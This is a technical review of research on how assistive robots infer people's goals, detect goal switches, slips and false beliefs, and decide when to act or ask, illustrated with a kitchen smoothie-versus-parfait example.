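No household assistant could use the method as it stands, but the analysis gives a reason to assume that goals rarely change. Without an assumption like this, behaviour alone can't show whether a goal changed. The low switch probability in the kitchen example and PRISM's penalty for rapid switching are two ways to build in such an assumption.

### Detecting a new target within half a second

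Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDER 2.0*, address the live problem. Their robot is an arm on a wheeled base. An operator drives it to a work area and then uses the arm to grasp something. The original GUIDER system keeps a score for every possible target, but it can get stuck on the first one after the operator has turned towards another. GUIDER 2.0 adds a switch detector, which takes a reading every 0.05 seconds:

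1. A neural network reads the last three seconds of motion, with more samples from the most recent moments. For the arm, this means the movement of the hand and joints. For the base, it includes speed, turning, the operator's commands and a local map. The network doesn't see the list of targets.
2. It estimates the probability that a switch has occurred within the last half second.
3. A second, smaller network combines the latest estimates with summaries of the motion and gives a switch probability.
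4. Switch probabilities above a threshold build up as evidence, which fades within a fraction of a second if they stop. The evidence controls a "gate" between 0 and 1.

The threshold for the base is 0.76. If the switch probability stays at 0.99 for three readings, or 0.15 seconds, the gate goes from 0 to 0.81.

The gate then affects how quickly the target scores change. When the arm's gate is fully open, the previously favoured target's score falls up to four times as fast as usual if the hand is no longer heading for it, and the score of the target that best fits the motion rises three times as fast. The detector doesn't identify the new target, so the system still has to infer it from the motion. In effect, GUIDER 2.0 has a switch probability that rises when the motion looks like a change of mind, whereas Jain and Argall's stayed at 0.1. False alarms also have less effect, because the previously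 favoured target's score falls almost no faster than usual if the hand is still heading for it.

To train the detector, Contreras and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of the base and 75,000 of the arm, two thirds of which included at least one change. The simulator set the timing and type of each change, a small language model chose the new target from a list and gave a reason, and a motion planner computed the path. A new shelf or object counted as a switch, but a new approach to the same shelf or a new grip on the same object did not. This labelling trained the detector to distinguish a new goal from a new way of reaching the old one.

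On simulated runs held back from training, the detector caught 96.9 percent of the base's switches (16,573 of 17,103) and 99.11 percent of the arm's (18,363 of 18,527) within half a second. It raised 1.57 false alarms a minute for the base and 0.15 for the arm. These rates don't show how many false alarms came from new routes to the same target. The test runs came from the same simulator as the training runs, and its planned movements may be more decisive than a person's.

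The researchers then ran both versions of GUIDER on 100 recorded trials in which 20 people steered a simulated robot. Both versions ended with the right work area every time, and GUIDER 2.0 settled on it 0.54 seconds sooner on average. But most of that gain came from a task in which people went straight to their target. In the two tasks that required people to redirect the base, GUIDER 2.0 was 0.04 seconds earlier on average in one and 0.17 seconds later in the other. It did better with the arm, recognising the new target about 0.7 seconds sooner when people switched from one cube to another. It gained nothing when people combined a change of work area with a switch from a can to a piece of fruit.

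Finally, the researchers used 20 recordings of people operating a real robot arm to make tea, fetch medicine or find belongings. GUIDER 2.0 settled on the right grasp sooner in 13 episodes and at the same time in seven. The average gain was 1.73 seconds but the median was only 0.14, so a few episodes account for most of it. The "switch" in these recordings was also a stand-in, the moment when the operator stopped positioning the arm and went for an object. That is closer to a new subgoal than to a change of mind.

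### Partners that switch strategy

In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a robot misses a switch in its partner's behaviour. In their simulation, two robot arms share a 60 by 40 centimetre workspace. One picks up and places objects. The other, its partner, follows one of four scripts: a Helper brings the object closer, a Competitor races to grab it, a Blocker gets in the way, and a Passive partner hardly moves. The partner changes script once, between steps 30 and 100 of a 200-step run.

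The UA-ToM detector is an add-on to an existing robot control model. It predicts the partner's next movement and treats a large error as a sign of a switch. It combines this signal with a running memory of the interaction and a second pass over the most recent steps. Just after a switch, its prediction error more than doubles, and its memory changes about 17 times as much in one step as usual.

Over 1,200 runs, robots with a detector averaged 1.11 collisions after the switch, while those without one averaged 2.34. This 52 percent reduction is an average over all the detectors. The table compares UA-ToM with the alternatives, including Adams and MacKay's change-point detection and a Bayesian filter based on later work by Baker and colleagues.

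| Detector | Switches caught within three steps | Collisions after the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UA-ToM | 85.7% | 1.01 |
| Mamba, a sequence model | 85.0% | 1.11 |
| Transformer, a sequence model | 82.5% | 1.29 |
| LIAM, a learned model of the partner | 62.4% | 0.99 |
| Change-point detection | 58.1% | 1.06 |
| GRU, a simple recurrent network | 33.2% | 1.15 |
| Bayesian theory-of-mind filter | 30.4% | 1.20 |
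| No detector | – | 2.34 |

Three steps take 150 milliseconds. Within five steps, or 250 milliseconds, every method caught every switch, so the large differences in the middle column come down to a tenth of a second. They also had no clear effect on safety, since LIAM missed more than a third of the switches at three steps and had the fewest collisions. (When the robots acted on their detections, Naik and colleagues report average delays of 9.9 to 12.5 steps, which is hard to square with a perfect record at five.)

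The safety benefit disappeared in longer runs. Over 300 steps, robots without a detector had 2.4 collisions after the switch, while robots with UA-ToM had 2.6, as did robots that were told exactly when the switch happened. Detection alone was therefore not enough to reduce collisions in these runs.

Naik and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, which matters because a detector that signalled a switch at every step would also catch every switch. In a separate test with a single training run, UA-ToM had an F1 score of 0.558. Missed switches and false alarms both lower F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, so at least one of these errors must have been common.

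The partners were scripts that switched strategies, and a change of strategy is not always a change of goal. A Helper that becomes a Competitor now tries to get the object for itself, which we could reasonably call a new goal. A Helper that becomes Passive may still have the same goal but have stopped contributing to it.

### Where the labels come from

GUIDER 2.0's detector and UA-ToM both learned from labels that a simulator supplied. These labels marked exactly when the target or the script changed, and UA-ToM's also identified the script the partner was following. Both methods need labels only for training. The simulator could supply them because it had caused the changes itself. Nobody has such labels for a real cook, who may have settled on a parfait some time before pouring the yogurt and may not be able to say when.

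The methods for unlabelled recordings could help to fill this gap. Researchers could use them to recover switch times from recordings of real people, then train a fast detector with those times as labels. Sheng and colleagues suggest something similar for robots that learn by imitation, where PRISM first divides up the demonstrations. But the detector would learn any mistakes in the labels. If PRISM had divided the recordings into reaching, gripping and carrying, the detector would report a goal change every time someone picked up a cup.

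## Telling a new goal from a mistake, a detour or a wrong model

GUIDER 2.0 and UA-ToM can detect that someone has started to behave differently, but they don't show why. When the cook pours yogurt into the glass instead of the blender, a new goal is only one possible reason. The table gives the next action that would support each explanation.

| Explanation | What has happened | Next action that would support it |
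| --- | --- | --- |
| A new goal | The cook now wants a parfait. | They layer fruit on the yogurt or get out the oats. |
| A slip | The cook still wants a smoothie but reached for the wrong container. | They stop and tip the yogurt into the blender. |
| A detour | The blender has broken, and the cook knows it. | They add berries to the glass and fetch a hand blender. |
| A false belief | The blender has only switched itself off to cool down, but the cook thinks it has broken. | They fetch the hand blender, and go back to the big one if it starts up again. |
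| A missing goal | The cook wants something that isn't in the assistant's goal set, such as a snack for a toddler. | They do something that serves none of the listed recipes, such as carrying the glass and a spoon out of the kitchen. |

A detour is hard to tell from a false belief. A cook who wrongly thinks the blender is broken acts just like one who knows it is, so the assistant has to look at the blender as well as the cook.

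An assistant can't recognise a goal that is missing from its list, because its probabilities have to add up to one over the goals that are on it. If the list contains only a smoothie and a parfait, the assistant will take a toddler's snack in a glass for a parfait.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

Watching for longer often helps, but there is a limit to what behaviour can show. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, R, combined with a planner, p, that turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and carelessness. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

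They prove that if we don't know how a person chooses, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour fits every reward. More data can't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This goes beyond the ambiguity that Shehab and colleagues describe, which remains even when we know how people choose.

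An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that it favours the wrong answers. For a cook who makes smoothies, the shortest programs include these:

- The cook wants nothing in particular and acts out of fixed habit.
- At every moment, the cook wants to do exactly what they are doing, and does it.
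- At every moment, the cook wants to avoid exactly what they are doing, and always does what they want least.

Each of these is little more than a description of the behaviour, so hardly any explanation can be shorter. The true explanation also has an opposite that is only two minus signs longer, in which all the cook's desires are reversed and the cook reliably acts against them.

The argument that the true explanation is longer than these explanations is informal. The true explanation has to include many details of human error, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on the programming language, since the true explanation could be the shortest in a contrived one.

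The paper's example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, although Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he does. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still have to assume something about how she chooses actions based on what she wants.

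*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that data can never change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. The choice between them doesn't matter for forecasting, but it matters a great deal for an assistant, which should help with the smoothie under one theory and prevent it under the other.

### Assumptions that narrow the options

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. The hope is that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will make the task possible.

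Noisily rational choice is one assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions. It rules out a cook who always does the opposite of what they want, because β, which sets how reliably a person chooses the better option, can't be negative. But it also treats every error as random, so someone who makes the same mistake repeatedly will seem to want the result.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume instead that people act sensibly given their own beliefs about how things work, even if those beliefs are wrong. Their method first watches people perform tasks with known goals and infers what beliefs would make their actions sensible, then uses those beliefs to interpret what they do when the goal is unknown. One task with a known goal isn't enough, because the person's behaviour would also fit a belief that every action leads straight to the goal.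 Several tasks with different goals rule this out. In simulations, learning the goal and the beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. For each thruster command, the assistant calculated where the craft would have gone in the slower game and chose the command that would take it there in the real one. The assistant could do this without information about the landing site. With this help, the rate of successful landings rose significantly. The players' average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

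This works because the researchers knew what people were trying to do in the practice tasks. A kitchen assistant could similarly learn a cook's habits on mornings when the cook has named the dish, provided the habits are the same on other mornings.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

People make different kinds of mistake, and a useful model of error has to distinguish them. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extend the planning model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which people look only a few steps ahead. Their version allows for three kinds of mistake:

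- **Mistaken goals.** At each step, there is a small chance that the person confuses their goal with a similar one, or recovers from such a confusion.
- **Mistaken plans.** The person doesn't look far enough ahead, as in the original model.
- **Mistaken actions.** At each step, there is a small chance that the person does something other than what they planned.

The observer then infers the goal that the person originally had in mind.

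In one experiment, 18 people watched a character look for a gem in the kind of maze Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had used. In one scene, the character uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, which puts the gem permanently out of reach. As soon as the door opened, both the people and the new model inferred that the character wanted the red gem. The standard noisy-action model shifted towards the yellow gem because that was the only one the character could still reach without a key.

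In the other experiment, 27 people watched a character stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the character spelled "paer", people concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". The standard model ranked words like "reap" higher because they take fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across the 16 scenes in each experiment, the full model's inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words, higher than any of the simpler models. Alanqary and colleagues tuned every model to fit those same judgements, but the full model still did better than the simpler ones across most settings.

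It didn't fit best in every case. For mistaken actions in the maze, models that allowed only for that kind of mistake fitted slightly better. In the word task, simpler models did slightly better on both mistaken plans and mistaken actions. The researchers suggest that the mistaken plans in that task were short enough to look like mistaken actions, since the character had to undo only one or two moves.

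People could often infer the goal without being able to say what had gone wrong. They noticed 81 percent of the mistakes in the maze and 70 percent in the word task, and never reported one that wasn't there. But they identified mistaken actions correctly only 20 percent of the time. An assistant may not need to identify the mistake either, if it only has to help with the right goal.

In the model, a person can confuse their goal for a while, but their original goal never changes. If a person spelled "paer", stopped, and then deliberately built "reap", the model would allow only two explanations, that they made a series of mistakes on the way to "pear" or that "reap" was their goal all along. An assistant tracking a cook's goals would need to allow for both temporary confusion and real goal changes.

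### Goals and false beliefs

To allow for false beliefs, the assistant can infer the goal and the person's belief about the world together, as in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*. In simplified form:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief | what the person has seen) × P(actions | goal, belief)

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a fuller version, in which the belief can change after every action. However, its experiments assume the character knows the true state of its world, so they don't test how well the method recovers false beliefs.

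Knowing what someone has seen is often the most useful way to tell these cases apart, because it limits what they can believe. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) shows this with two similar videos of a person reaching for a box. In one, the person missed part of what happened and is reaching for the wrong box, so the system infers that a helper should hand over a different one. In the other, the person watched the whole process, so the system infers that they want to throw the box away. Similarly, a cook who was out of the room when the blender started working again probably still thinks it is broken.

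Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, tested this kind of inference on real people. Teams of three played a search-and-rescue game in Minecraft, using markers to describe what was in each room. One player in each team had a different key to the markers, so they could misread them. The software identified false beliefs from what the players saw and did, significantly better than chance and about as accurately as human observers.

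Not every false belief needs correcting. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a test in which a robot should stay silent until a false belief hinders someone. In one scene, a man looks for an apple in the wrong place, and the robot steps in only after he fails to find it.

### When the person and the assistant picture the task differently

A person's picture of the task also affects what they leave unsaid. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre. The metro would get them to the museum, but they would miss sights they hadn't mentioned because they expected to pass them anyway.

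The method looks for unstated subgoals among the "bottlenecks" in the person's picture, the places every route would have to pass through. The assistant usually doesn't know the exact picture, so it collects the bottlenecks from every picture the person might have. If one plan can visit them all, the assistant can satisfy the person without learning which ones they cared about. Otherwise it has to ask. In three of four simulated environments, on grids of 64 cells, it needed about 3 questions, compared with about 12 when it asked about every bottleneck. The researchers haven't yet tested the method with real users.

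In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) ask when an assistant can recover what someone wants even though that person has wrong beliefs about the environment. In their example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly and compares two short clips of its movement. The robot takes one step left, away from the treasure, in clip A and two steps towards the treasure in clip B. The person prefers A because they wrongly think that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. If the assistant assumes that the person knows the real layout, it will conclude that they like the left side of the grid.

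The proposed solution is to score each clip in two parts:

score = rewards during the clip + the person's own estimate of the rewards still to come

The false belief then affects only the estimate, which is high at the left edge, and the reward stays attached to the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward learned this way correctly expresses what the person wants, even if the person's picture of the world is wrong. The proof assumes that some reward function can express the person's preferences between complete futures, and that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue under one consistent picture.

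This theorem is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's limit because it depends on an assumption about how people choose. It also needs far more evidence than a single breakfast provides, because it starts from the person's preferences between all possible clips. In practice, these would have to come from explicit comparisons.

### Noticing that no listed goal fits

All of these methods start with a list of possible goals, or at least with some assumption about what people might want. If the real goal isn't on the list, the assistant needs a way to notice. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use β for this. They treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's behaviour, and not as a measure of how rational the person is. The robot estimates it live:

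new belief in β ∝ P(action | β, goal) × old belief in β

The robot needs to consider only about ten values of β. After each update, it moves its belief slightly back towards even odds, much as a switch probability does with goals. If there are several possible goals, it updates its belief in every combination of goal and β. When β is high, the robot predicts that the person will head straight for a goal. When β falls, no listed goal explains what the person is doing, and the robot's predictions spread out in all directions.

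In the two-dish kitchen, suppose that β is either normal, which gives the probabilities used earlier, or zero, which makes the cook equally likely to use the blender, use the glass, fetch berries or do anything else. The assistant starts with a 5 percent belief that β is zero. The cook then does something that fits neither dish. If β is normal, this has a probability of 0.05 under either recipe. If β is zero, the probability is 0.25, so the odds that β is zero rise by a factor of 5. The assistant's belief that β is zero rises to 21 percent after one such action, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three.

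A switch between listed goals can also lower the estimate of β if the model doesn't allow for switches. Suppose the cook uses the blender twice and then the glass twice. If the assistant assumes a fixed goal, the probability it gives to β being zero rises from 5 to 19 percent. With a switch probability of 0.05, it stays at about 5 percent, because a switch to the parfait explains the actions. A fall in the estimate is therefore better evidence of a missing goal when the model allows for switches between listed goals.

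Fisac and colleagues tested the method with a simulated drone that had to fly past a walking person. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and compared live estimates of β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known target, all three versions did about equally well. In other walks, people went around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. The live version almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while both fixed versions flew closer to the person.

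In the remaining walks, people visited two listed targets and then returned to the start, which wasn't on the list. The live version was several seconds faster than the others but kept about the same distance from the person. The walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the drone.

The spill caused a detour on the way to a goal on the robot's list, whereas the return to the start was a goal missing from the list. Both make the robot less confident in its model, so a low β shows that the model is failing but not why. A drone can sensibly keep its distance in either case, but a kitchen assistant would still have to work out whether the cook wants a smoothie.

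### How long it takes to notice

In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculate how quickly such a method can react. They treat the robot's belief as a state that the person's movements change, then search for the movements that would bring that belief to 90 percent soonest or latest.

In their pedestrian example, the robot wrongly assumes that a person in a bookshop is heading for the door. The robot considers two values of β, 0 and 1, starts with even odds and makes an observation every 0.45 seconds. Depending on where the person starts, it needs at least 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, to become 90 percent confident that its model is wrong. In that time, someone walking at the example's speed of 0.6 metres a second covers about 0.5 to 1.6 metres.

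These best-case times assume that the person moves in whatever way exposes the error fastest. Real people could take longer. Detection is quick in the open space near the door, where the person can walk directly away from it. It is slower in a cramped corner, where every move that avoids the shelves could also be the start of a route to the door. The robot also takes longer if it starts with high confidence in its model.

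Bajcsy and colleagues also calculated worst-case times for a self-driving car facing an oncoming driver who might turn or go straight. In simulations, planners that stopped preparing for both possibilities after a third of a second had collisions when they started with even odds or with higher odds on the wrong possibility. Planners that prepared for both until the worst-case time kept the cars about half a metre apart on average.

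Faster computers can shorten only part of this delay, because the robot still has to wait for the person to do something informative. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks goal and β together and predicts a person's movements by simulating 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. It produces about 125 predictions a second for one person, around 300 times as many as a plain version on an ordinary processor.

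They tested the system on a real robot that patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room while up to five people walked between randomly chosen targets. With five people and 21 possible targets, the system made 11 predictions a second. At first the robot was too cautious because the predictions filled most of the free space. The researchers fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone standing still.

Lu and colleagues handle goal changes by resetting the robot's belief to even odds over every combination of goal and β when a person leaves a target. This suits people who finish one errand before starting the next, but it wouldn't help with a cook who abandons a smoothie halfway. They don't report how often the robot inferred the right target or how long it took to detect a new one. There were also some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people not moving as the model assumed.

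## What the assistant does once it suspects a change

A kitchen robot that suspects the cook has switched from a smoothie to a parfait must still choose what to do next. It could carry on with the smoothie, start on the parfait, wait, do a job that both dishes need, set things up so that the cook's next move shows which dish they are making, or ask. The best choice depends on how likely the change is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

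### The cost of switching too early or too late

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked through a similar decision for LookOut, an email assistant that could open the user's calendar and fill in an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then weighed the four outcomes of helping or not helping when the user did or didn't want help. This gives a threshold probability above which helping is better. If the assistant can also ask a question, there are two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, acted above the upper one, and asked in between.

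The same reasoning applies to a goal change. Let p be the robot's belief that the cook now wants a parfait, E the cost of switching too early (the cook still wants a smoothie), and L the cost of switching too late (the cook already wants a parfait). Switching has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × E < p × L, which means p > E / (E + L)

Suppose the robot's next job commits it to one dish. It can pour water into the blender for a smoothie or tip oats onto the yogurt in the glass for a parfait. Water is easy to pour away, so adding it by mistake wastes 2 steps. Oats spoil the yogurt for a smoothie, so that mistake wastes 6. The robot should then switch only if p is above 6/8, or 0.75. If the two step counts were swapped, the threshold would be 0.25.

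Suppose also that the penalty is 0.7 steps for a question, which always gets a correct answer, and 1 step for an idle turn. All these penalties are invented. The table combines them with the beliefs from the earlier kitchen example, in which the cook uses the blender twice and then the glass, and the switch probability is 0.05.

| Robot's next move | Expected cost after one glass action (p = 0.43) | Expected cost after two (p = 0.90) |
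| --- | --- | --- |
| Pour water into the blender | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Tip oats into the glass | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Ask, then do the right job | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Do a job both dishes need, then decide | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stand idle, then decide | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The shared job is the best option in both columns because the robot sees another of the cook's actions before it commits and loses nothing by waiting. Standing idle provides the same information but wastes a turn. If no shared jobs are left, the robot should ask after one glass action and switch after two.

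When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. This followed Horvitz's principle that it's better to do less and get it right. LookOut also waited before offering help, and waited longer for longer messages, because people wanted time to read them first.

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) uses a similar calculation for a robot that has to work out which object someone is pointing at. The value of acting now is the probability of the most likely object multiplied by the reward for choosing correctly. The value of asking is the expected reward after the answer, minus a penalty for asking. If the reward is 10 and the more likely of two objects has a probability of 0.57, a question that would identify the object is worth asking if the penalty is less than 4.3. But the rule treats every wrong choice as equally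 bad, so it would need separate penalties for early and late switches to handle the case above.

### Deciding which past actions still count

To find a job that several dishes need, the robot has to know which dishes are still possible. After a goal change, that depends on which of the cook's past actions it still counts as evidence. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose and colleagues handle this by tracking subsets of those actions. A subset is consistent if the robot knows a way of making one of its 30 recipes that includes every action in the subset. The method works as follows:

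1. Add the cook's latest action to every subset the robot is tracking.
2. If at least one subset is still consistent, assume that the goal hasn't changed. If none is, infer a change.
3. After a change, drop past actions, starting with the least general, which are those that appear in the fewest known ways of making the recipes. Keep up to three subsets that are consistent with the latest action.
4. For each subset, look three moves ahead and score the robot's possible actions by how many of the remaining recipes they would help with. Take the first action of the best plan, then repeat after the cook's next move.

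Suppose the cook has fetched sugar and switched on the blender. Both actions fit a smoothie. The cook then decides to make a parfait and pours yogurt into the glass. No recipe includes both running the blender and pouring yogurt into a glass, so the robot infers that the cook's goal has changed.

Once the assistant suspects a change, it has to decide which of the observed actions to keep. In the recipe list that Ghose and colleagues published in 2026, sugar goes into all six smoothies and all six parfaits, while only the smoothies and three pasta dishes need the blender. The blender action is less general, so the robot drops it first. That leaves the sugar and the yogurt in the glass, which fit all six parfaits. If the robot kept the whole history, no recipe would match, and if it discarded everything, it would lose the record that the sugar is already on the counter.

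All six parfaits contain oats, four contain berries and three contain nuts, so fetching oats scores 6, fetching strawberries 4 and fetching nuts 3. The robot fetches the oats and leaves the choice of fruit, nuts or chocolate to the cook, whose next move will narrow down which parfait they are making. Ghose and colleagues call moves that do this "differentiating actions".

The robot can steer the cook this way partly because the rules of the task make them take turns and don't let either of them wait or repeat an action. As the robot uses up the general jobs, the cook has to do more specific ones. In a real kitchen, the cook could stand back and watch instead.

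### How well the subset method worked

Ghose and colleagues tested the method on every possible switch from one of the 30 recipes to another, 870 in all, and averaged the results over three trials. One simulated cook never changed goals. Another changed once and made no mistakes, and a third changed once and had a 10 percent chance of a mistake at each step. A faultless collaboration took 28.7 steps on average.

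The four measures were how soon the robot first guessed the new goal after a switch, how late it made its last wrong guess, how many unnecessary steps the pair took, and how often the robot's guess was right. The main baseline was Jain and Argall's recursive Bayesian method. Two other baselines choose actions that should reveal the person's goal but assume this goal stays fixed.

When the cook switched goals, the new method identified the new goal sooner than the baselines, and a higher share of its guesses were correct. It also kept unnecessary steps low with all three cooks. When the cook didn't switch, the new method converged on the right goal at about the same point as the recursive Bayesian method, roughly halfway through.

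The two methods differ in both how they handle goal changes and how they choose the robot's actions. The recursive Bayesian robot picks the action most similar to the cook's last one, while the new method plans ahead and tries to prompt moves that reveal the cook's goal. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the consistency test.

The physical test used the smoothie-to-parfait scene, with one of the researchers as the only participant. After the yogurt went into the glass, the robot fetched oatmeal and added fruit. With the recursive Bayesian method, the robot struggled to recognise the parfait until the final step. But the researcher switched goals at a planned moment, took an action that revealed the new goal, and made no mistakes, so the test shows only that the method can run on a real robot.

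### When the consistency test is late or wrong

Under this test, the robot infers a change only when no subset fits any recipe, so it is slow to notice one when the old and new goals share many steps. Salads and stews both use lettuce, cucumber, onion and tomato. A cook who switches from a salad to a stew while gathering vegetables may do several more things that fit both, and the robot has no reason to infer a change until the cook does something that fits neither the salad nor any other recipe.

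If everything the cook did for the salad also belongs in the stew, the full history fits the stew and the test never detects the switch. This may do little harm, because a separate classifier estimates which recipe is most likely and can still shift its estimate towards the stew. A late detection does no harm while the robot is doing jobs that both dishes need, but it becomes a serious problem if the robot tips vegetables into the salad bowl just after the cook has decided to use the pan.

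The test can also react too soon, because it doesn't allow for a small probability that the cook made a mistake. Suppose a cook making a smoothie switches on the blender, then fetches lettuce by mistake. No recipe includes both actions, so the robot infers a change. It always keeps the latest action, so it now plans for a salad or a stew. When the cook pours yogurt into the blender, the robot infers a second change and returns to the smoothie. One mistake has caused two false alarms and perhaps a wasted turn. The simulations included a cook who made mistakes, which put the robot in situations like this, but none of the four measures counts false alarms separately.

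### Steering the cook towards a telling choice

A robot can create an informative moment before it has any reason to suspect a change. In their 2026 paper, Ghose and colleagues define a critical decision point as a situation in which people with different goals would do different things next. They measure this by comparing the probabilities of the next action under each pair of goals:

informativeness = sum over pairs of goals of the distance between P(next action | first goal) and P(next action | second goal)

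One simple distance is the sum of the absolute differences. With the earlier kitchen probabilities, the blender and the glass each contribute 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the distance is 1.1 out of a possible 2. If the berries are still in the fridge and the cook would almost certainly fetch them next for either dish, the distance is close to zero. By fetching the berries itself, the robot helps the cook and also makes the cook's next move more informative.

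The robot looks four moves ahead and considers both how useful its actions would be across the possible recipes and how much it could expect to learn. Considering both worked better than considering either alone. A robot that considered only usefulness kept doing general jobs and avoided the specific ones that would have finished the dish.

The 30 recipes needed an average of 18.7 steps. In simulations of all of them, the pair took an average of 0.70 extra steps with the full method, 7.02 with a method that aimed to maximise information at each step, and 11.0 with a Bayesian method that didn't steer the person. A version of the full method that ignored past actions when looking for critical decision points took 9.46 extra steps. In one test on a real robot, that version fetched both a glass and a mixing spoon, which no recipe uses together. The full method took one extra step in that test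 and three in another, while the alternatives took seven to ten. One of the researchers again played the cook.

The same idea worked against an opponent in a game of hide-and-seek. The robot drove the hider towards a place where possible routes diverged, then moved out of sight and watched which one the hider took. The robot caught the hider sooner this way than with two other strategies.

However, this study assumes a fixed goal, so one informative move towards a parfait may not outweigh the earlier evidence for a smoothie. It also assumes that people make no mistakes. *I've Changed My Mind* used an earlier version of the method as one of its fixed-goal baselines, and Ghose and colleagues note that this baseline often missed goal changes. Critical decision points are a good way to get clearer evidence, but the robot also needs a model that lets a new goal replace an old one. Separately,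 steering can affect what people want as well as what they reveal.

### Asking when the answer is worth the interruption

Asking a question can settle in a few seconds what might take several more actions to work out, but people mind if the assistant asks too often. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a system that tries to get the benefit of questions without asking too many. The person first states some preferences, such as "something sweet and healthy". A language model then suggests goals that fit both the preferences and the person's actions, so BALI doesn't need a fixed set of goals.

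BALI measures its uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely. It asks a question when

entropy of its belief > interruption cost × ln(number of plausible goals)

The penalty for interrupting is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages repeated questions. Entropy over n goals is at most ln(n), so the rule amounts to asking when uncertainty, as a share of its maximum, exceeds the current penalty. In the two-dish kitchen, that share is 99 percent after the first glass action and 46 percent after the second. With a minimum penalty of 0.5, the robot may ask after the first action but not after the second.

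BALI chooses a question by estimating how much uncertainty would remain after each possible answer. "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" is a good question if the plausible goals are oatmeal and a parfait, but not if they are a smoothie and a parfait, which are both served chilled.

Whether BALI asks a question depends on how uncertain the robot already is, and the value of the answer only affects which question it picks. Ghose and colleagues describe it more loosely, as asking only when the expected information outweighs the interruption. The rule also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so BALI could interrupt a cook over a trivial choice between two parfaits as readily as it would to prevent a spoiled meal. Horvitz's thresholds avoid this by including the value of each outcome.

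The researchers ran 967 simulated collaborations in which BALI didn't know the list of recipes. Without questions, it made 4.9 mistakes per collaboration, compared with 11.4 to 13.4 for methods that relied on words or actions alone. Questions reduced this to 4.1 with a small language model and 3.1 with a larger one. BALI asked about two questions per collaboration. Most of the reduction in mistakes therefore came from combining words with actions and planning ahead. Questions made more difference to goal inference, and raised the share of correct first guesses from 57.5 percent to 75.2 percent with the small model. (The paper also puts BALI's last wrong guess within the first 7 percent of the collaboration, which is hard to square with that accuracy.)

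BALI did better still when it had the 30 recipes and many ways of making each one. It made 0.12 mistakes per collaboration when it asked no questions, and none when it could ask them, which took only 1.23 questions on average. These conditions are much closer to those in *I've Changed My Mind*, where the robot also knew the recipes.

Three members of the research group who hadn't worked on the project then tried BALI on a real robot. One asked for "something healthy" and began making a salad. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and the answer ruled out a stew. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each step, long enough for a cook to do something that makes its question pointless.

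Nobody has yet tested BALI with a goal that changes. BALI adds each answer to the preferences that guide its later actions, so an answer about the smoothie could mislead it once the cook wants a parfait. To handle a switch, it would need a way to reconsider old answers, as the subset method does with old actions.
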